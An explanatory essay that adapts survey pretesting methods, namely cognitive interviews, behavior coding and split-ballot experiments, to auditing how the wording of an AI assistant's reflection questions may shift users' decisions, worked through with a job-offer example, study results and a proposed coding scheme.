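# Cognitive interviews, behavior coding and split-ballot experiments as tests of the questions AI assistants ask

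## What is an assistant's reflection question, and why test it with survey methods?

Survey researchers have pretested their questions, meaning tested them before use, since about the 1930s, because people misread questions that seem clear to their writers and because changing a few words can change the answers. Three of their methods, the cognitive interview, behavior coding and the split-ballot experiment, might also work for a newer kind of question, the kind an AI assistant asks. An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that converses in ordinary language.

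Most of an assistant's questions only collect what it needs for a task, such as dates or a file format. An assistant asks a reflection question to help a user think through their own view or decision, without recommending an answer. The user's conclusion is the stance, decision or ranking of values they state after the exchange. Survey methods could help show whether the wording of a reflection question changes that conclusion, though this use of them is still a proposal. Researchers have compared reflective assistants with no assistant or with a fixed writing exercise, but no published trial seems to have kept the assistant the same and varied only the wording of its questions.

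Suppose a user is offered a job in another city and wants help deciding whether to take it. The assistant could reply with a recommendation ("Take it") or an argument (the new job pays more, and the user has complained of boredom for a year). It could also ask a reflection question, such as "What would you regret missing if you stayed?" or "What would you regret losing if you left?" Both questions sound considerate and leave the decision to the user, but the first prompts the user to think about what the new city offers, while the second prompts them to think about what they have now.

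In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States talk with an assistant of this kind for seven minutes about a public policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), before discussing the policy in groups of three. In the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that users do not normally see, the researchers told the assistant not to persuade the user, change their opinion or teach them the right answer. They contrast this design with earlier experiments, including dialogues that weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, in which the AI mostly supplied the reasoning and evidence and the person evaluated them.

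### How a question can influence without recommending

Whoever asks a question picks its topic. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering of language models, draws on the communication scholar Robert Entman's theory of framing, which holds that a message can shape interpretation by making some things salient, apart from any factual claim in it. A question makes no factual claim, so it shapes interpretation mostly through salience. This effect can be deliberate and benign. In *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), a study of an assistant that helps office workers think ahead about their meetings, the assistant often moved the subject from the user's role in a meeting to the value they saw in it. Someone who has just described their role may well come to a different view about whether to attend than someone who has just described the meeting's value.

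Neutral instructions do not remove this choice. Before each reply, Li and colleagues' assistant has to consider what remains important but unexplored in the user's thinking, so someone or something must decide what counts as important. The prompt also lets the assistant raise one competing consideration directly when that would help, but not a string of objections. Raising a consideration this way falls between asking and arguing. So does a question like "Wouldn't you always wonder about the job you turned down?", which is also an argument for taking the job.

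Questions can also make unwarranted assumptions. *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questionnaires* (Presser, Rothgeb and colleagues, 2004) lists these among the faults that a small number of trial interviews often uncovers. Both job questions make the unwarranted assumption that the user would regret something. They also assume that staying and leaving are the only options, when the user might take the job remotely or ask the present employer for more money.

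Even a user with a settled view may reach a different conclusion depending on which question the assistant asks. The chapter *Measurement*, on aging and the psychology of self-report, suggests why. Most people can easily give reasons why divorce should be easier to get and reasons why it should be harder. When a survey question offers both alternatives, the answer depends on which one the respondent considers first. If a job offer is a close call, the user probably has reasons on both sides too.

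Leaving a consideration out can matter as much as raising one. Doherty, Dolan and colleagues (2017), in *Circumventing the “Ick” Factor*, interviewed shoppers in Ireland about organ donation and randomly assigned the 349 who were not donors to three versions of a questionnaire. One group answered every item, a second skipped 16 items about feelings, such as whether the idea of donation is somewhat disgusting, and a third skipped only the 12 negatively worded ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, average intention to donate was 4.43 with the full questionnaire, 4.95 without the items about feelings and 4.88 without the negative ones. Only the gap between the first two figures was statistically significant. The paper estimates that gap at 0.52 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.86. This interval allows for similarity among shoppers at the same center, a correction that is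 unreliable with only four centers. An ordinary comparison of the two averages gives a wider interval, from about 0.05 to 1, which still excludes zero. Acceptance of a donor card differed in the same direction (59.7 percent against 66.7), but that difference could easily be chance. The questionnaire items were also statements to rate, some with a vivid idea built in, so an open question from an assistant may have less effect.

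Both job questions ask about regret, and research on the effects of such questions has had mixed results. *Increasing organ donation via anticipated regret (INORDAR)* (2012), a trial protocol, describes anticipated regret as the regret a person expects to feel over doing or not doing something, and holds that the wish to avoid it can lead people either to act or not to act. In a pilot study that Doherty and colleagues describe, almost 22 percent of people who answered questions about regret reported registering as organ donors, against 13 percent of a control group. The follow-up, with 14,509 Scottish adults, checked the register itself and found the highest registration among people who had received no questionnaire.

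The closest match to an assistant's open question comes from Baldwin, Rochefort and Rothman (2025), in *Testing autonomous motivation as a mechanism of anticipated regret intervention techniques*. They asked some of 263 college students to imagine catching flu after skipping the vaccine, and to write why they might regret it. These students scored higher than the control group on autonomous motivation, the sense that getting vaccinated was their own choice and mattered to them (0.39 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect). But the question had no direct effect on whether they intended to get the vaccine or later reported getting it. The study fell 55 people short of its planned size, so it could have missed a modest effect. Even so, it is a good reason not to assume that "What would you regret missing if you stayed?" makes people leave. Such questions need testing because their wording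 makes it easy to guess which way they influence people, but not by how much.

### What happens when someone answers a question

Survey researchers have a standard account of where a question can go wrong. Tourangeau (1984), in *Cognitive Sciences and Survey Methods*, split the respondent's task into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant facts, making a judgment if the question calls for one, and reporting an answer. His example was a survey that asks whether people have seen a doctor in the past two weeks.

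At the first step, some respondents will take "the past two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the one before, while others will count back 14 days. The job questions are vaguer. "If you stayed" could mean staying for good or until the next offer, and users who read it differently are in effect answering different questions.

At the second step, people forget, or merge two similar visits to the doctor into one. A user thinking about a job mostly recalls considerations rather than events, and only a few will come to mind in a short chat. Tourangeau stressed that context guides which background knowledge a person uses, and here the question is a large part of the context.

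Judgment goes wrong when a respondent remembers the visit but gets its date wrong; people tend to remember emotionally charged events as more recent than they were. The job questions require a harder judgment, because the user has to predict a feeling and then decide how much it matters. A user can easily picture losing a weekly dinner with friends, but may give a better pension too little weight because missing it is harder to picture.

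Finally, respondents may know the true answer but give a different one. According to Tourangeau, people omit some things to avoid embarrassment and invent others to avoid disappointing the interviewer. A user might leave out that the other city appeals to them mainly because it is far from a parent. Whether people hold back less with a program than with a person could differ between users.

Tourangeau did not claim that everyone goes through the steps in order. Some respondents choose an answer before the interviewer has finished reading the question. Likewise, a user who has privately accepted the job can answer either question fluently without weighing anything. In a later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that the four-step approach still generates useful research but neglects motivational and social sources of error. Those could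 matter a good deal in a chat, where a user may be tired of the topic or want to sound sensible.

A survey researcher wants the answer itself, but the answer to an assistant's reflection question is a stage on the way to a conclusion, so the question acts like an earlier item in a questionnaire. A summary in the bibliography *surveys abstracts* explains how earlier items can affect each of the four steps in answering a later one. They can supply a framework for interpreting it, make some beliefs easier to recall, suggest a standard of comparison, and create pressure to be consistent or to appear moderate. All of these effects are at work when a user has just typed three things they would regret losing and the assistant asks, "So where does that leave you?"

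### From the dress rehearsal to a set of methods

For much of the history of surveys, as far as Presser and colleagues can tell from thin records, the usual pretest was a dress rehearsal. Interviewers each completed a handful of interviews as they would in the real survey, then met with the researchers for a debriefing on what had gone badly. Leading practitioners had great faith in this method, though no scientific evidence supported their confidence. One wrote in 1983 that 12 to 25 cases usually revealed the major difficulties.

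Interviewers can't report a misunderstanding if the respondent gives no sign of it. A developer reading chat logs would have the same problem. For example, a user who took "if you stayed" to mean "for one more year" would leave an answer that looks normal.

In the mid-1960s the British researcher William Belson sent interviewers back to Londoners the day after a survey to ask what they had thought the questions meant. The idea caught on only two decades later, after survey researchers and cognitive psychologists began to work together. In 1985 the US National Center for Health Statistics set up the first laboratory for this kind of testing. *Improving Survey Quality Through Pretesting* (DeMaio, Rothgeb and Hess, 1998) describes a general shift from relying on questionnaire designers and interviewers to learning about problems from respondents themselves. Researchers still rehearse the whole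 survey, in what is now called a pilot study. *Pretesting* (Caspar, Peytcheva and colleagues, 2016) advises them to do this after testing particular parts of the survey, such as the wording of single items.

Three survey methods suit an assistant's questions best. In a cognitive interview, a person answers a draft question and explains how they understood it and reached their answer. They may think aloud while answering, with little prompting, or respond to a verbal probe, which is a direct follow-up such as "What did you take this word to mean?"

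In behavior coding, researchers assign standard codes to what the asker and answerer do in recorded exchanges, such as when the answerer asks for clarification. They count the codes for each question and consider revising the questions that show many signs of trouble.

A split-ballot experiment randomly assigns people to different versions of a question, so any difference in answers beyond what chance would produce is due to the version.

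Only the experiment can establish that the two job questions lead to different conclusions, but the interviews and behavior coding can help explain why. A difference would not by itself prove a fault, because a reflection question is meant to help people form a view, not to measure one as a survey question does.

### What a developer can see and an outside auditor cannot

A developer or an outside auditor, perhaps a university group or a regulator, could run these tests as part of an audit. An audit examines a system against a stated standard and keeps enough of the evidence on record for someone else to check the finding. An outside auditor usually has much less information to work with than the developer.

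The developer writes the system prompt, holds the conversation logs and can assign users at random to different versions of the assistant. It can also decide how much freedom the model has to reword questions. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes a platform for AI-led interviews whose designer can have the system ask the main questions word for word, or let it rephrase them to clear up a misunderstanding or refer back to something said earlier. A developer could give half of the users who mention a job offer one of the regret questions and the other half its counterpart.

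An outside auditor normally starts with only the conversation. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports that system prompts remain largely opaque to users and other stakeholders, and that industry practice varies dramatically. Li and colleagues printed their system prompt in full, so anyone can see that it allows the assistant to raise a competing consideration, but the developer of a commercial product may not publish its prompt. The auditor can still recruit people, watch them use the assistant, interview them about its questions and code the transcripts they agree to share. The auditor can also run randomized experiments, but only on things they control, such as what participants type first or which copied assistant questions they read. Participants see a copied question without the conversation that led up to it, and the developer may change the model halfway through the study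 without telling anyone.

The developer's logs are incomplete too, because they record what users type but not what they decide after closing the chat, such as accepting the job the next morning. To learn that, the developer would have to ask them, as the auditor does.

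## What can cognitive interviews show about how a question is understood?

A developer can ask users whether they took the job, but it is harder to find out what they thought the assistant was asking. A user who took "if you stayed" to mean one more year does not know it could be read another way. Cognitive interviews can reveal such readings. They work well for finding out what a question means to people, but poorly for finding out whether it changed their minds, because people often don't know what influenced them and the interview may also change their minds.

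### How a cognitive interview works

Researchers first recruit volunteers. Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a how-to guide for survey researchers, suggests using newspapers, flyers and support groups, and gives $25 to $50 as the going rate for an hour at the time. He looks for people with the characteristic that the survey is about, spread across ages, sexes and income levels, and doesn't attempt a random sample. He also tests the screening questions on people who lack the characteristic, to check that the questions exclude them. For the job questions, most participants should have a real offer in another city. A few who have only seen an advertisement would be worth including, because an assistant may well ask them the same questions, and "if you left" is vaguer for someone without an offer.

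Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, in the University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, recommend sessions of about an hour and never over 90 minutes. The interviewer begins by explaining that the session tests the questions, not the participant. Willis finds it helps to add that the interviewer didn't write the questions, so participants needn't worry about hurting anyone's feelings.

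Participants need some practice before a think-aloud interview, because few people narrate their thoughts naturally. Willis has them count the windows in their home and describe what they see as they count. The interviewer then does little more than read the questions aloud and say "tell me what you're thinking" when the participant falls silent. In one of his examples, the question is how many times the participant has talked to a doctor in the last 12 months. The participant wonders aloud whether to count a neighbor who is a doctor, the children's pediatrician and a chiropractor, and can't give a number. The interviewer learns, without asking, that "talked to a doctor" is unclear.

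In verbal probing, the interviewer asks follow-up questions such as "What does the term 'outpatient' mean to you?" and "Was that easy or hard to answer?" Most interviewers probe concurrently, meaning straight after each answer, while the thoughts are fresh. They can also probe retrospectively, after the last question, to avoid disturbing participants while they answer. But Willis warns that by then participants may have forgotten what they were thinking and may make up an explanation.

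Afterward, the interviewers write comments under each question. In a sample comment that Willis prints, all four participants had trouble with "How far do you routinely travel to get health care?" Three said it depended on which provider they were visiting. The fourth said five miles, but the answer options were all lengths of time. The interviewer asked the researchers what they wanted to know, such as the time it takes to reach the provider a person sees most or to get to a routine check-up, rather than proposing a better wording.

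To count problems, researchers also need to categorize them. Conrad and Blair, in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, use four categories: word meaning, logic (including unwarranted assumptions), time periods, and memory or mental arithmetic. In the job questions, the vague "if you stayed" would be a time problem, and the assumption of regret would be a logic problem. Researchers then revise the question and test it on new people. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong advise at least two rounds, with a week or more for each.

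### Should the interviewer listen or probe?

The think-aloud comes from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who set out its theory in 1980. Conrad, Blair and Tracy's *Verbal Reports Are Data!* explains the theory with a tourist lost in Paris. The tourist can report spotting the Eiffel Tower, finding it on the map and planning a route to the Louvre, because each step passes through working memory, the small store of things a person is holding in mind. The tourist can't report how they recognized the tower, because recognition is automatic. According to Ericsson and Simon, thinking aloud may slow people down but doesn't otherwise alter their thinking, as long as the task is mainly verbal and people report their thoughts without explaining or evaluating them. An interviewer who follows this theory therefore intervenes as little as possible.

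Willis leans toward probing because many people are bad at thinking aloud and simply answer the question, while some wander off the subject. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong add that an interviewer who waits for signs of trouble can miss a silent misinterpretation. The user who is picturing one more year could talk fluently about the lease, the office and the weekly dinner with friends without saying how long they expect to stay.

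Probing has a drawback too, as Conrad and Blair found when they compared the usual practice with a more restrained one. Eight interviewers each conducted five interviews using a 49-question questionnaire. Four had more than five years' experience and worked as they normally did. The other four were junior staff, whom the researchers trained for two days. They were to probe only when the participant showed a sign of trouble, such as a long silence or a changed answer, and to refer to that sign ("You took some time to answer; can you tell me why?"). Four coders then listened to all 40 recordings and noted where they heard a problem.

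The listeners often disagreed. Conrad and Blair measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. When an interviewer and a coder judged only whether a participant had a problem with a question, their average kappa was 0.31. It was 0.38 for the restrained interviews and 0.24 for the usual kind. Counting every problem that at least one coder had heard gave 0.42 per question. Requiring two coders to agree reduced this to 0.09, and requiring all four reduced it to 0.004, about 1% of the original count.

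Much of the disagreement may come from the probes. The experienced interviewers probed about four times as often as the junior ones and reported one and a half times as many problems. In 36 percent of their probes, they asked about the meaning of a word or phrase that the participant had shown no sign of misunderstanding, compared with 5 percent for the junior interviewers. One participant, for example, had no trouble restating a question about how the police treat domestic violence, but the interviewer then asked what "just a family matter" meant. People can understand a phrase well enough to answer a question and still struggle to define it, so a coder who hears them struggle can't tell whether the difficulty came from the original question or from the probe.

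This doesn't prove that restrained probing is better. The two groups of interviewers also differed in education and experience, and Conrad and Blair had no independent way to tell which problems were real, so the junior interviewers may have missed some. There is some evidence that cognitive interviews find real faults. In a study described by Conrad and Blair, Willis and Schechter used cognitive interviews to predict how five survey questions would fare in the field, then gave the original wordings to one sample of people and the revised wordings to another. The answers matched the predictions for four questions and partly matched them for the fifth. Five questions is not many, but this is a harder test than agreement between listeners. Anyone testing an assistant's questions should at least have two people code each interview separately and report how many problems both heard.

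### What people can't report

Some problems with a question don't show up in what people say, whatever method the interviewer uses. Conrad and colleagues give the example of a woman who already knows that she has never had an allergic reaction to a medicine. When a survey asks her about it, she recalls the fact at once and has nothing to report about how she reached her answer. Her silence doesn't show that the question is clear. The same is true of a user who has already privately accepted the job when an assistant asks about it.

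In other cases people readily give reasons, but not the ones that influenced them. Conrad and colleagues cite work by Wilson, LaFleur and Anderson in which voters' preferences among candidates depended largely on how much they had seen of each candidate and which party their parents supported. Few voters would mention either if asked for their reasons, though they can easily give others. Similarly, a user who decides to stay may credit the pension, when they were actually swayed by thinking of their friends after the assistant asked about losing things.

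The interviewer should therefore not ask users whether the assistant's question influenced them, because most will answer with a theory about themselves. How much they like the assistant is no better guide, since in one trial with real users, their opinions of the assistant did not predict how far their values shifted. What a user took a phrase to mean, or what they pictured while typing, is much closer to what people can report.

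### How many interviews does it take to find a fault?

Researchers usually conduct only a small number of cognitive interviews. Willis thinks that four can be enough for an early round, and that researchers seldom need more than 12 to 15 before they stop to discuss the results. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, worked out what researchers can expect to find with samples of that size.

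Suppose that a fault affects a proportion p of the people who answer a question, and that when it occurs the interviewer or coder notices it with probability d. The chance of seeing the fault in any one interview is then d × p, and the chance of missing it is 1 − d × p. The chance of missing it in n interviews running is (1 − d × p)^n, so the chance P of seeing it at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − d × p)^n

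Solving for n gives the number of interviews a researcher needs for a chosen value of P:

n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − d × p)

If one user in ten reads "if you stayed" as "for one more year", and the interviewer notices this half the time, five interviews have a 23 percent chance of catching the reading and 15 have a 54 percent chance. The researcher would need 32 interviews for an 80 percent chance and 59 for a 95 percent chance. If four users in ten read it that way, five interviews would catch it two times in three and 15 would almost always do so. These figures are only a planning aid, because nobody can separately measure how common a reading is and how often interviewers notice it. The calculation also treats the interviews as independent, which they may not be if all the participants came from the same support group.

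In *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings*, Blair, Conrad and colleagues (2006) tested how many problems smaller studies would miss. They deliberately damaged the wording of 60 survey questions. Ten interviewers then conducted 90 interviews, in which two coders found 210 different problems. The researchers drew many samples of different sizes from these interviews and found an average of 46 problems in samples of five, 93 in samples of 15 and 169 in samples of 50. The problems that a panel of experts rated as most serious tended to appear early, but larger samples kept adding serious ones. The total of 210 may be too high because the coders could have heard problems that weren't there, in which case the extra interviews would have added false alarms as well as real problems.

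Blair and Conrad report that Willis has defended small samples by arguing that cognitive interviews aren't meant to estimate how common a problem is, that one interview can be enough to expose a fault, and that careful choice of participants makes up for low numbers. They reply that nobody can know beforehand whether the fifth interview or the fiftieth will expose the fault. The case for larger samples is strong for an assistant. If it asks a million people the regret question and one in ten thinks it is about the next year, 100,000 people will be considering something other than what the developer intended.

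A developer could use a handful of interviews to remove the glaring faults and then switch to a cheaper method, such as web probing. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe how people answer a questionnaire online and see standard probes after certain questions, with no interviewer. A developer could do the same at the end of a chat, although no one would be there to follow up an odd answer.

### A protocol for the job questions

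When researchers use cognitive interviews to test an assistant's questions, it is better to probe after the chat ends, using the transcript to help the participant remember. If the interviewer probes after each question, the participant in effect reflects with the interviewer as well as the assistant, and the interviewer isn't part of the product. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn that even in ordinary surveys, probes about one question can create difficulties with later ones.

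A session could run like this:

1. The participant, who has a real job offer, marks on a scale from 0 (certain to stay) to 100 (certain to leave) where they stand. This is the pre-measure, a record of their stance before the exchange.
2. They discuss the decision with the assistant for as long as they like, without interruption, while the interviewer records the screen. Half of the participants, chosen at random, get "What would you regret missing if you stayed?" and the others get "What would you regret losing if you left?"
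3. They mark the same scale again and write a sentence or two on where they now stand. The interviewer must have this conclusion in hand before asking anything.
4. The interviewer replays the transcript, stops at each of the assistant's questions, and works through the probes below in order.

| What the interviewer wants to learn | Probe | What to look out for |
|---|---|---|
| What the user thought the assistant was asking | "What did you take this question to be asking?" Then: "When you pictured staying, how long did you have in mind?" | Different time spans; a user who answered about the job when the question was about the city |
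| What came to mind for the first time | "Which of the things you typed here had you thought about before today, and which were new?" | New thoughts that are all on one side of the decision |
| What the user left out | "Did you think of anything here that you didn't type?" Then: "Is there anything important to this decision that never came up?" | Options the question ruled out, such as working remotely; private reasons, such as distance from a parent |
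| What the user thought the assistant favored | "Did the assistant seem to favor staying, favor leaving, or favor neither?" Then: "Can you show me where you noticed that?" | Different impressions from the two questions; users pointing to the same phrase |

The probe about what the assistant favored comes last because it could make participants suspicious, and they might then reread the whole conversation suspiciously. It offers all three possibilities, as Willis recommends, because "Did you feel pushed toward leaving?" would suggest an answer. Even so, participants may sometimes answer "neither" out of politeness. The guidelines from Michigan report that asking people to comment directly on a text's wording worked well with Spanish and Russian speakers but less well with Chinese and Korean speakers, and a probe about the assistant's leanings asks for the same kind of judgment.

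The interviewer can add probes when the recording shows a sign of trouble, such as a long reply that someone typed and then deleted. Asking "You started to write something else here; what was it?" is less likely to create a problem than asking someone to define "regret", because the first question refers to something that happened.

Users' reports of which thoughts were new are the weakest part of this protocol, because once an idea seems obvious, people can easily believe they always had it. A list of considerations written before the chat would be a more reliable check. But writing the list would also make users reflect on the decision, so the assistant's question might then prompt fewer new thoughts.

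Random assignment in step 2 lets the researcher compare how people understood the two questions. In a Michigan study of questions about disability, which Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe, researchers randomly assigned participants in cognitive interviews to one of two question orders, and people interpreted the questions differently depending on the order. With ten or so users per version, a researcher might learn that most users asked the "missing" question pictured themselves in the new city, while most asked the "losing" question pictured a farewell party. That is too few users to yet give a useful estimate of how much each question changed users' ratings on the scale, on average.

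An outside auditor can follow the same steps, apart from the random assignment.

### When the test is also a form of reflection

Reactivity is a change in people's thinking or answers caused by measuring them. Willis noticed that thinking aloud makes participants put more effort into a question. In a survey pretest, this may make the question look more demanding, or better understood, than it will be in the field. Reactivity is a much bigger problem when testing a reflection question, because the question is meant to make people think harder. If a participant talks through a job offer for half an hour and changes their mind, the researcher can't tell whether the assistant's question or thinking aloud caused the change.

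*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best) provides the best evidence on reactivity, the effect that reporting thoughts has on how people do a task. It combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made practically no difference to how well people did (a correlation of −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero), but people asked to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent group. All the procedures tended to slow people down.

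That result covers tasks on which researchers can score performance, and they can't score a decision about whether to move to another city. A person could weigh a job offer equally well whether or not they were thinking aloud and still decide differently. People thinking aloud about their own lives are hard to keep from explaining their reasons, and giving reasons did change performance. An average near zero can also hide effects in opposite directions. Conrad and colleagues cite an experiment by Russo, Johnson and Stephens in which thinking aloud made people less accurate at mental arithmetic and more accurate at a gambling task.

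An experiment on strawberry jam is closer to the job decision because it concerned preferences. Wilson and Schooler, whose study Conrad and colleagues also describe, had people rate several brands, and half of them first wrote down the reasons for their preferences. The ratings of people who wrote reasons agreed little with those of experts, while the ratings of the others agreed closely. Giving reasons can evidently change what people say they prefer. It does not follow that it makes job decisions worse, because experts are no authority on whether someone should take a job.

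The jam experiment also resembles the chat itself, because a user who types an answer to "What would you regret losing if you left?" writes down reasons before making a choice. The assistant's question may therefore have a similar effect even without a researcher present, and a think-aloud would add to any such effect.

Adding a comparison group that does not think aloud would separate the two. The researcher would randomly assign users to think aloud while they chat or to chat in silence, record a pre-measure and a conclusion for everyone, and save all probes until afterward. Since both groups use the same assistant, any difference in how far they move, beyond what chance would produce, comes from thinking aloud. The researcher should compare both the net shift (the average change, counting direction) and the absolute shift (the average size of the change, ignoring direction), because thinking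 aloud might push some users toward staying and others toward leaving, and these changes could cancel out in the net shift.

To compare the two regret questions, a researcher needs four arms (randomly assigned conditions), so that each question is tested both with users thinking aloud and with users silent. For example, silent users who get the "missing" question might end up 8 points closer to leaving on the 100-point scale than those who get the "losing" question, while among users who think aloud the gap might be only 2 points, perhaps because talking led them to consider both sides whichever question they got. A researcher who studied only the think-aloud sessions would then wrongly conclude that the wording hardly mattered for ordinary users. The gap could also be wider among users who think aloud, in which case the interviews would exaggerate the influence of the wording.

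An experiment like this needs many more people than a round of cognitive interviews. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that thinking aloud changes the gap between the two questions by half a standard deviation, a researcher would need about 125 users in each arm, or 500 in all. A developer who can't recruit that many should rely on the silent sessions with probes at the end, and use think-alouds for ideas about what might be wrong with a question.

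## How can the behavior of assistant and user be coded from transcripts?

Thinking aloud can change the decision a researcher wants to study. Coding a transcript avoids this problem because the conversation is already over. Behavior coding shows how an assistant questions people and how they react, but not whether the questions changed their conclusions.

### How survey researchers code an interview

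In *Methods of Behavior Coding of Survey Interviews*, Ongena and Dijkstra compared 48 coding schemes and traced them back to one that Charles Cannell, Floyd Fowler and Kent Marquis devised in 1968. It had 12 codes, and observers could use it without a tape recorder. A year later, Marquis and Cannell were coding from tapes with 47 codes. The early researchers mainly wanted to find out which interviewers worked badly, but they soon saw that respondents' behavior mattered just as much. If many respondents stumble over the same question, no matter which interviewer reads it, the question is probably at fault.

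Twenty years later, Cannell helped turn this idea into a pretest at the University of Michigan. For *New Techniques for Pretesting Survey Questions* (1989), Cannell, Oksenberg and colleagues had six interviewers telephone 60 people and ask them 60 questions from existing health surveys. Three experienced interviewers learned the codes in a few hours and coded the tapes. The only interviewer behavior they coded was how faithfully each question was read out, because after that interviewers mostly react to the respondent.

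| Behavior | What the coder hears | Agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight change | The interviewer alters a minor word but not the meaning | 0.73 |
| Major change | The interviewer alters the meaning, or stops reading because the respondent has cut in | 0.72 |
| Interruption | The respondent answers before the interviewer has finished | 0.90 |
| Clarification | The respondent asks for a repeat or an explanation, or sounds unsure what the question means | 0.93 |
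| Qualified answer | The respondent gives a usable answer but doubts its accuracy | 0.56 |
| Inadequate answer | The respondent's answer doesn't supply what the question asks for | 0.85 |
| Don't know | The respondent says they don't know | 0.86 |
| Refusal | The respondent declines to answer | Too rare to calculate |

For each question, Cannell and colleagues calculated the percentage of interviews in which each behavior occurred at least once, and treated 15 percent or more as a sign that the question needed attention. For example, when they asked whether high blood pressure "definitely increases, probably increases, probably does not, or definitely does not increase" the chance of heart disease, 77 percent of respondents gave an inadequate answer, most of them saying just "definitely" or "probably". They changed the options to a large effect, some effect, little effect or no effect, and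 the share of inadequate answers fell to 12 percent in a new round of interviews.

Other revisions had less effect. The researchers rewrote 33 questions with high rates of inadequate answers, and the average rate fell from 37 to 20 percent. Rewriting did not improve three questions that drew many "don't know" answers. Questions chosen for their high rates tend to have lower rates when asked again, even without rewriting, but Cannell and colleagues examined this possibility and thought it explained little of the improvement.

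The 15 percent cutoff is a rule of thumb, and the Michigan researchers acknowledge that someone has to decide what rate counts as a problem. Fifteen percent of 60 interviews is nine people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 26 percent. A developer with thousands of conversations could estimate the rate much more precisely, then set the cutoff by what is at stake, lower for questions about leaving a spouse than for questions about choosing a holiday.

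Coders can't count a misunderstanding that neither party notices. The Michigan interviewers asked respondents follow-up questions about what 18 of the questions had meant to them, and at least 15 percent had misunderstood each of 12 questions. Requests for clarification had reached 15 percent for only five of those 12. In one case, about a third of the people who said they had done no exercise in the past four weeks mentioned some, mainly walking, when the interviewer asked again.

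### Do two coders hear the same thing?

The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If p_o is the proportion of cases on which they agree and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

An example from the Michigan project shows why the correction for chance matters. After the interviews, two groups of interviewers met separately to discuss the questionnaire, and the researchers noted which questions each group described as hard to read aloud. Of the 59 questions the researchers could compare, both groups named one question, neither named 46, and only one group named the other 12. The groups therefore agreed on 47 questions, or 80 percent.

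The two groups agreed on 79.7 percent of the 59 questions, but one group had named only 10 questions and the other only 4. If they had picked at random, both would have passed over a question 77 percent of the time (49/59 × 55/59) and both would have named it 1 percent of the time (10/59 × 4/59), for about 79 percent agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.797 − 0.786) / (1 − 0.786), or 0.05, which means the groups agreed barely more than they would have by chance.

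The researchers made the same comparison for questions that respondents had trouble understanding or answering. The groups agreed on 78 percent of all the questions, slightly less than before. But each group had named more than half the questions, so they would have agreed on only 52 percent by chance, and kappa was 0.54.

To measure how well coders agreed on recorded behavior, a member of the research staff independently coded 19 of the interviews. The kappas in the table are much higher than the average of 0.31 that Conrad and Blair found for problems in cognitive interviews, probably because an interruption is easier to hear than a misunderstanding. Agreement was lowest for qualified answers, where the coder has to decide whether "about twice, I suppose" expresses doubt or is just the way someone talks. People coding an assistant's questions are likely to have similar trouble judging tone.

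### Counting codes or following the sequence

Researchers can count how often each behavior occurs, as the Michigan team did, or study which behaviors tend to follow others. Sequence analysis could show, for instance, whether inadequate answers usually come after the interviewer has reworded the question.

Ongena and Dijkstra explain that assigning codes to everything between one question and the next is quick but loses the order of events. Giving every utterance its own code keeps the order and also lets the coder tell what didn't happen, but it is hardly feasible without special software. Some researchers compromise by coding each question together with its reply.

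Counting behaviors without recording their order can hide important differences between conversations. Suppose the assistant asks "What would you regret losing if you left?", the user replies "I never said I'd regret anything", and the assistant then asks a more open question. In another conversation, the user objects to something the assistant said earlier, and the assistant changes the subject by asking the regret question. Both conversations contain one objection and one question about regret, so the counts of these behaviors are the same. Only the order shows that the assistant dropped its assumption about regret in the first conversation and introduced it in the second.

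Full coding is easier with chats than with telephone calls because the text is already typed and divided into turns. Coders still have to split up the turns, since one assistant message may contain a compliment, a summary and two questions.

In a good survey sequence, the interviewer reads the question as written and the respondent gives a usable answer at once. According to Ongena and Dijkstra, the share of exchanges that go this way can range from 35 to 95 percent across questions in the same survey. Reflection questions have no such ideal sequence. "I don't know, I hadn't thought about that" is a failed answer in a survey, but it may be a sign that a reflection question is working. Coders should record such replies, but nobody should apply a 15 percent rule to them.

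### A scheme for an assistant's questions

Most assistants have no script to misread, so the codes for question reading are of little use. The code for a "suggestive probe", a follow-up that hints at an answer, is closer to what is needed. Fifteen of the 48 schemes include it, and in some studies interviewers used suggestive probes in as many as a third of exchanges. Survey researchers treat these probes as interviewer mistakes, but an assistant's developer needs to know more precisely what the question suggests, and in which direction. The scheme proposed below is meant to capture this.

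| Code | What the coder looks for | Example from the job conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | | |
| Presupposition | The question takes for granted something the user hasn't said | "What would you regret missing if you stayed?", to a user who hasn't mentioned regret |
| One-sided wording | The question invites reasons for only one option | "What excites you about the new city?" |
| First consideration | Which consideration the assistant raises first, and which option it favors | Asking about the higher pay before asking about friends |
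| Follow-up | The question presses the user on a reason they have given; the coder notes which option that reason supports | "Does the pension really matter that much to you?" |
| **User** | | |
| Request for clarification | The user asks what the question means | "Stayed for how long?" |
| Objection | The user rejects the question or something it assumes | "I never said I'd regret it" |
| Adoption of terms | In a later message, the user repeats a loaded word that the assistant introduced | "I'd be uprooting everyone", after the assistant wrote "uproot" |

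Coders need the whole conversation to apply these codes. For example, "What would you regret losing?" presupposes nothing if the user has just written "I'm afraid I'd regret it". Because someone who answers a question about regret will naturally use the word "regret", coders should count a user as adopting a term only if it appears after the immediate reply, ideally in the user's conclusion.

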